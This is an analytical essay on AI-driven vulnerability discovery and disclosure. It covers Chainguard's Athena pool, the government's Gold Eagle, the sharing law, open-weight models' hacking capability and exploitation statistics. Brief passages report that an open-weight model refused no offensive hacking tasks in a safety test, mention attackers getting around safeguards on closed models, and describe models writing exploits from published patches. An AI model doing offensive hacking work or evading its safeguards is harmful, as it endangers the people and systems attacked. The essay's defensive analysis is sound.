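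Chainguard uses the notorious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, to show what happens without such preparation. A patch existed early, but by Chainguard's account a hundred thousand security teams then did the same emergency work by hand, searching for the same code and writing the same filters. They had to start again when the first patch proved incomplete. If partners had prepared their filters and repaired builds in advance, they could have released them all at the moment of disclosure, though they would still have had to redo some of the work for the second patch.

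A shared pool is also meant to keep companies from privately fixing the same library in different ways. Suppose two cloud providers each patch their own copy of a parser, and one patch leaves a way to trigger the flaw. Their customers would have no easy way to tell which copy is safe, and the maintainers might never see either fix. With a pool, there is one fix to examine, and maintainers should get fewer duplicate reports.

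### How much does pooling take away from attackers?

Chainguard argues that the more organizations join Athena, the fewer flaws are left for an attacker to find. That doesn't fit very well with its statement that the findings in the pool rarely overlap, even though they cluster in the same few dozen libraries.

Suppose two banks scan the same library, each finds 20 flaws, and only two flaws are on both lists. The second bank found a tenth of the flaws the first bank found, so it presumably found about a tenth of all the flaws in the library, which puts the total near 200. Together the banks have found 38, and an attacker scanning the library would mostly find the other 162. If the lists had shared 16 flaws, the same calculation would give a total of 25, of which the banks would have found 24.

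The true total is probably higher still, because the estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Both banks will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

Merging duplicates saves work only if there are many of them, so both benefits of pooling depend on researchers often finding the same flaws. The amount of overlap has varied. Torvalds complained that researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same Linux flaws, and Anthropic's ledger had more than 1,600 duplicates by November. Overlap may be high in famous projects that everyone scans and low in the old versions that Athena's members run. If so, Athena would help those members mainly by producing fixes and less by exhausting the supply of flaws.

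### Who has to wait

JPMorganChase, BNY and Morgan Stanley are in the coalition. A small credit union that isn't a member may run the same library, and for 30 days the banks can install a repaired build while the credit union can't. It's unclear whether members pay to join, but they get the builds through Chainguard Libraries, a product Chainguard sells.

The credit union is no worse off than if nobody had found the flaw, as long as nobody leaks it and no attacker finds it independently. It is worse off than if Chainguard had published the fix as soon as it was ready and the credit union had installed it quickly, which is hard for a small institution. A head start is also a reasonable reward for organizations that contribute findings, and without one some of them would probably keep their findings to themselves.

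Still, early access is part of what Chainguard offers, so it has a commercial reason not to shorten embargoes. Its promise that "everyone stays protected", member or not, is too strong. Even on disclosure day, customers of Chainguard Libraries can get the members' patches through a service they already use, while others may get a text file of changes and have to rebuild the software themselves.

### Every recipient can leak

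The Athena page lists 27 organizations besides Chainguard. If each had a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows how quickly a small risk adds up. If only five of them received a particular kind of flaw, the chance of a leak among them would be about 5%.

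Details of a flaw can leak without theft or carelessness. Members can compare a private build with the public version, and a filter that recognizes an attack contains some information about it. A recipient can also decide it has good reason to act early. The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard, which holds Athena's members to their embargoes, of doing this in October, when the company shipped fixes before the agreed date because of reported attacks.

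### The skeleton key

Chainguard's July post twice compares a pool of secret flaws to a skeleton key, but neither comparison refers to Athena in its current form. The first is about a pool whose operator lacks the means to defend it. The second is about a single pool for everyone's findings, which would be "a skeleton key for the whole internet". Chainguard adds that nobody should be comfortable with that, including whoever holds it.

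The comparison fits Athena well because Athena writes exploit tests to check its fixes, so a thief could get working attacks along with the descriptions of the flaws. Chainguard runs these tests in disposable virtual machines, which helps if one goes wrong, but the findings and the tests still have to be stored somewhere.

Chainguard's main answer is that Athena is "a flow, not a vault", meaning that findings leave once Athena has fixed them. A thief can steal only what is still under embargo at the time, so a pool is dangerous if it clears slowly, whatever its size. The post says "if our pool is growing, we're failing", which gives readers a way to judge Athena.

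Athena seems to have been failing that test over the summer, when it took in thousands of findings and published none. The September post that The Hacker News republished concedes that the public hadn't known how many findings Chainguard was "sitting on". Some fixes may have reached maintainers quietly, but keeping the pool from growing would have taken thousands.

The 30-day head start makes this harder. At a steady rate, the size of the pool equals the number of findings that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days each one stays. Athena took in about 20,000 findings in the three weeks before the July update, or about 950 a day. If each stays at least 30 days so that members can install the repaired build, the pool would hold at least about 28,500. With a 90-day embargo, it would hold about 85,000. Duplicates and false findings reduce these figures, and the rate has probably fallen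 since July, but Chainguard can't offer members a long head start and also keep the pool small.

The argument also works only for a single theft. An intruder who stayed in the system unnoticed for a year could copy each finding as it came in and end up with nearly all of them, however fast Athena worked.

Chainguard promised in July to publish three better measures than the size of the pool: the median time from finding to shipped fix, the share of fixes that need no human work, and the share that maintainers accept. It warned that the early numbers wouldn't look good. The Athena page has none of these measures, only a total of validated flaws, which is the kind of number Chainguard had told readers not to accept as an answer.

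### Vetting, routing and anonymity

To limit who sees what, Chainguard has a person review each security partner's description of what it can block before any secret details go out, according to the July update. Software matches each flaw to suitable partners, so a company that can only inspect web traffic shouldn't receive a flaw that an attacker can use only from a user's own computer. Each matched partner accepts or declines the flaw, which improves later matching.

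This is a sensible design, and the 24% and 5% in the leak example suggest how much it could help. The published purpose of the human review is to confirm who the partner is and what it can do. That doesn't include how well the partner protects secrets, though Chainguard may check that too. A partner also has some reason to overstate its abilities, because it then sees more.

Anonymity mainly protects the organizations that submit findings. A bank can report a flaw without revealing to competitors or thieves that it runs the faulty software. Members receive combined, anonymized information about each other's submissions. Anonymity doesn't make a stolen finding less dangerous, because a thief can exploit the flaw without knowing who reported it.

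Chainguard also thinks there should be a few large pools, so that no single theft exposes every flaw. It expects governments to insist on more than one, since no country will want to send secret flaws in its own infrastructure through another country's pool. Too many pools would be a problem because they would all hold flaws in the same libraries, and one pool's announcement could expose another's secret. Each pair of operators would need to agree on announcement dates, and the number of pairs rises from 10 with five pools to 435 with thirty. The argument is good, but it also favors Chainguard, which already runs a large pool.

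### Gold Eagle and Project Lightwell

The US government launched its own pool, Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026, after an executive order in June. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it, with help from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the federal cybersecurity agency. Gold Eagle takes in findings, checks them, and tries to stop people from scanning for or fixing the same flaw twice. A team of government and industry engineers then decides which flaws to fix first.

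IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, which sells supported versions of open source software, had announced Project Lightwell in May. Poireault quotes a Red Hat engineer who says the project's mission is to help the company's enterprise customers when the package versions they use are at risk. Chainguard's business is close to that, so its jibe about a "five-billion-dollar press release" is aimed at a competitor.

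| | Athena | Gold Eagle | Project Lightwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Chainguard | Treasury and other federal agencies | IBM and Red Hat |
| Where the money comes from | Presumably mostly Chainguard | Existing federal resources | $5 billion in backing |
| Whom it serves first | Members and security partners | Software vendors, system operators and federal agencies | Red Hat's enterprise customers |

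In principle, Gold Eagle is the fairest of the three to the water plant, because the plant counts as critical infrastructure even without a contract with a software company. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that participation is voluntary and that one aim is to get checked information to system operators faster. But that information is of limited use if the plant has nobody to act on it. Athena's filters require less work from the plant, provided its traffic passes through a company that applies them.

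Gold Eagle faces the same risk of leaks as Athena. At its launch, officials told The Record that it was already taking in flaws, but that its administrators were still creating a system to distribute them without leaks. By September it was disclosing them through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that the cybersecurity agency already used for this purpose.

Government control raises another concern, because the Pentagon also attacks foreign computer networks and could use unpatched flaws to do so. Companies therefore have reason to ask what happens to the flaws they find, though the Pentagon's role isn't evidence that anyone has misused one.

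The September post is favorable to Gold Eagle. It argues that governments can't easily control what AI models can do, but can influence who learns of a flaw first and whether slow operators get a head start. That is a fairly generous position for a company whose own pool makes its members among the first to learn of flaws.

### The sharing law now expires on 11 December

Companies that pool flaws in the United States rely partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law protects them from some lawsuits when they use defensive measures or share information about threats with the government or each other. It also gives them some confidentiality and protection from regulators. Its antitrust protection for working together on security matters for a coalition in which competing banks exchange information.

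The law was due to lapse on 30 September, but Congress extended it to 11 December through a temporary spending bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). This was the latest in a series of short renewals and lapses since the law's original ten-year term ended in 2025.

On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the information sharing law for another ten years. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defense bill, but the Senate did not. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who wants new limits on the federal cybersecurity agency in return for renewal because he believes its past practices threatened free speech. The Trump administration wants the law renewed without conditions.

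Federal funding runs out on the same day. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 30 November 2026) describes another temporary spending bill, lasting until February or March, as the most likely outcome. Congress could use that bill to extend the sharing law again, as it did with the last one. If Congress passes neither a spending bill nor an extension, Gold Eagle could lose its funding and its legal basis at the same time. A senior White House official said in July that without the law the program would be "fundamentally challenged".

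Athena doesn't depend on federal money, and a lapse wouldn't make sharing illegal. Its members could still set confidentiality terms by contract, as Wiley Rein suggests private pools may already do. But a contract between two banks can't bind a regulator or an outsider who sues them. Their lawyers would probably want to review each exchange more closely, which would slow sharing and leave each flaw in the pool for longer.

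## How long before attackers can do the same?

An open-weight model as good at hacking as the first version of Mythos may have been due as early as October 2026, or may not arrive until the middle of 2027. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it on their own machines. Anthropic restricts Mythos and puts safeguards on Fable, but nobody can enforce safeguards on a model people run themselves. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

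Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

### A gap of six to seven months

On 16 October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, matching the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

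The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two slightly older open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap is smaller for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the best open-weight model was about three months behind on 3 December. A model can therefore come close to the leaders overall and still be well behind at hacking.

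Chainguard's six-hour run could have used any of three versions of Mythos. Adding Lee and Barry's gap to each release date gives a rough date for an open-weight equivalent:

| Version | Release | Six to seven months later |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 7 October to 7 November 2026 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 December 2026 to 9 January 2027 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 March to 1 April 2027 |

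Counting from Chainguard's post of 15 September instead gives mid-March to mid-April 2027.

The table assumes that the gap stays constant, that test scores predict how well a model would do in a search like Chainguard's, and that Mythos Preview was an ordinary step forward. But Epoch AI's June review put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws. If closed models in general need until November to catch up, and open-weight models need another six to seven months, the date moves to May or June 2027. Epoch AI's range for the lead is three to 13 months, which would put the date between January and December 2027.

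GLM-5.3 doesn't seem to have caught up with Mythos Preview. If Lee and Barry are counting back from its August release, it matched the best closed models of January or February, which came before Mythos Preview.

If the 90-day embargo on the flaws from the six-hour run started with the post, it ends on 14 December 2026. An open-weight model as capable as Mythos 5.1 would probably come too late for attackers to find the flaws before then, but one as capable as Mythos Preview might by then have been available for two months. Some attackers may not need to wait for an open-weight model, because they can try to get around the safeguards on a closed one, and a government may have a strong model of its own.

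Chainguard's results may have depended on its own engineering as well as on Mythos, and an attacker who downloads a model doesn't get that engineering with it. But an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, and Chainguard reported a dozen, so a noticeably weaker model could still be good enough.

### Other models already find unknown flaws

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, combined two lists for a total of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Only 126 published CVEs came from Project Glasswing, so nearly 90% of the flaws came from elsewhere. Some of the people who found those may also have used Claude, but mostly older or weaker versions, since few people had Mythos. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber as tools that find bugs far faster than people can alone.

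The CVE catalogue supports the same conclusion. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the catalogue's growth this year. Anthropic, however, accounts for very few of the entries. The people reporting these flaws are mostly defenders, and attackers don't file CVEs, but attackers can use most of the same tools.

Attackers can also work backwards from a published fix, and open-weight models are already good at that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 29 October report in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published in the source code but not yet shipped to users. The exploits were "one-click", meaning they still required some action from the victim.

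The flaws in Chainguard's report may therefore be more dangerous on the day the fix comes out than on the day an open-weight model matches Mythos.

### How often do attackers use new flaws?

Attackers exploit very few of the flaws that are published as CVEs. VulnCheck puts the share at a steady 1.4% or so, and its catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026. VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another tracker's count, according to Cornelißen.

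If the number of flaws doubles and attackers still use the same share of them, defenders have twice as many attacks to deal with. At 1.4%, attackers would use about 670 of 48,150 flaws and about 1,400 of 100,222.

The real increase over 2025 was probably smaller, because a higher share of CVEs was exploited that year. Garrity found 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but 45% more CVEs. That implies that about 1.8% of CVEs, or roughly 450 flaws, were exploited in the second half of 2025. If the first half was similar, the year had about 900 exploited flaws. The 1,363 by mid-November 2026 are therefore an increase of about half, with six weeks of the year left.

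Most of the growth seems to have come after June. Garrity counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or about 80 a month. To reach 1,363 by 13 November, the total had to grow by more than 190 a month. But Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, including VulnCheck's, had only 674 for the first eight months. Attacks may have risen sharply in the autumn, but it seems at least as likely that the counts include different things.

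Zero Day Clock also avoids dividing exploited flaws by published CVEs, partly because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the total without making anyone less safe. Another problem is that attackers often use flaws from earlier years. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop. That is much lower than the 1.8% calculated from Garrity's figures, probably because the catalogue also includes older flaws that attackers had only just started to use. So the 1.4% is a rough indicator, not the probability that attackers will use a particular new flaw.

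A flaw that lets attackers run code without logging in (a pre-auth RCE) should be much more likely than average to be exploited. The nearest public comparison for Chainguard's dozen may be OpenEMR, an open source medical records system for which more than 100 CVEs came out in November. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports attacks on decoy systems that VulnCheck had set up. Attackers were using five of the flaws within 24 hours of VulnCheck assigning the CVE numbers on 8 November, and they used six of the new flaws over the next three weeks. That is at most 6% of the batch, but one was enough to put a clinic at risk if it hadn't installed the fixes. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, so a few attackers can be enough to make a batch of flaws dangerous.

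Attackers don't seem to favor flaws that AI found. They had used 14 of the 1,061 on Garrity's combined list, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for all flaws. Garrity concludes that people have overhyped AI's effect on attacks, but that the risk is real. That was a reasonable reading of the first half of the year. The figures are weaker evidence about 2027, because during those six months mostly defenders had the most capable models.

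### Do exploits now arrive before disclosure?

Chainguard claims that attackers now exploit flaws before disclosure. If so, publishing fixes faster wouldn't be enough, because the attacks would already have started. Two public data sets give different estimates of how common this is.

In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, attackers had used about 116 of the 495 exploited flaws (23.4%) on or before the day the CVE came out. The share in 2025 was 28.9%. Even the lower figure may overstate the support for Chainguard's claim, because "on or before" includes attacks that began a few hours after publication.

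Google's numbers fit the claim better. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google counted an average of 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, 11 of them zero-days. Attackers therefore exploited about 61% of the flaws before the maker released a fix. Google counts far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck, whose catalogue includes many website add-ons, and that probably explains much of the difference.

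But the "now" in Chainguard's claim is wrong by either count. In 2025, Google counted an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month, of which eight (76%) were zero-days. The monthly average for zero-days has since risen by three, while the average for flaws that were already public has risen from 2.5 to seven. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, suggests attackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches and announcements than to look for new flaws.

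That is some of the best evidence that attackers weren't doing what Chainguard did with Mythos, at least up to August. It isn't conclusive, because both companies can only count attacks that somebody noticed, and a careful attacker with a private zero-day may go undetected for years.

Attackers are clearly exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure. The median time from publication of a CVE to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Garrity. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a much faster figure from the security company Rapid7. The two companies must be tracking different flaws, because VulnCheck's median would be under a week if 71% of attacks on the flaws it tracks had started that soon. Garrity also found that the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication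 had barely changed, at roughly 200. A small number of flaws are therefore attacked almost at once, and the rest are attacked months later or never.

The Firefox result suggests a version of Chainguard's claim that may be easier to defend. If a project publishes a fix in its source code days before it ships the update, an attacker with an open-weight model could have an exploit before most users hear about the flaw. Open source projects develop in public, so they can't easily hide their fixes.

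### Slow the models or speed up the fixes?

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, opens his September post by agreeing with an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just published. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". The risks he lists include the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. He wrote the essay partly because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

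Lorenc replies, in the post that The Hacker News republished, that "pacing has two ends". One is the development of the models, which Lorenc leaves to Amodei and governments. The other is handling what the models find, which involves disclosure, patching and the software itself. Lorenc says slowing development gives defenders time, which they should use to get fixes to hospitals and power grids faster. Lorenc doubts that governments can do much about development. If they regulate too little, an American company may build a dangerous model by accident, and if they regulate too much, someone builds it elsewhere. Lorenc doesn't think anyone can govern open source at all, and so prefers programs like Gold Eagle.

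The two proposals can work against each other. Suppose closed models are six months of progress ahead, and their makers then work at half speed for six months while open-weight companies keep their pace. The lead shrinks to three months, so defenders with access to closed models have less of a head start on attackers who use open ones. The lead would shrink less if open-weight companies depend on copying the leaders, because then they would slow down too.

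But the usefulness of a lead depends less on its size than on how quickly fixes spread. With thousands of reported flaws still unfixed, Lorenc's second end does look like the more urgent problem for open source. Chainguard sells products for this part of the problem.

Amodei also has a stake in the argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race between companies is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly answers this by proposing principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists principles including testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei also argues that whether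 people can misuse a model for cyberattacks depends on the safeguards its developers build. That is true of Fable, but much less true of a model that anyone can download and alter.

### The June withdrawal

The US government had already tried restricting access to AI models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government forced the company to withdraw them, and they did not return until 1 July. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the government limited access to citizens only, that Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5, and that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day later.

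CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Uren (2026) therefore overstated the case in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which argued two weeks into the withdrawal that restricting Mythos no longer made much difference because free models had come so close. A lead of six to seven months is also about twice the usual 90-day embargo, so it leaves time to fix a lot of flaws if somebody does the work.

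The withdrawal was a poor test of whether restricting models protects anyone. It began only three days after the models' release and lasted 19 days, about a tenth of the gap. It also couldn't affect a Chinese model that anyone could download. No published figures show that attacks fell in those weeks, but yearly and half-yearly counts would be unlikely to show such a short drop.

The harm to defenders is easier to see. Project Glasswing had just expanded abroad, and a restriction to citizens would cut off many of the people it was meant to help. Garrity thinks access to the best models is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Open source maintainers may have lost little in 19 days, since they already had more reports than they could handle. Companies that find and repair flaws in their own code had more to lose. But the restriction covered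 only the two newest models, so some companies could perhaps have kept using Mythos Preview.
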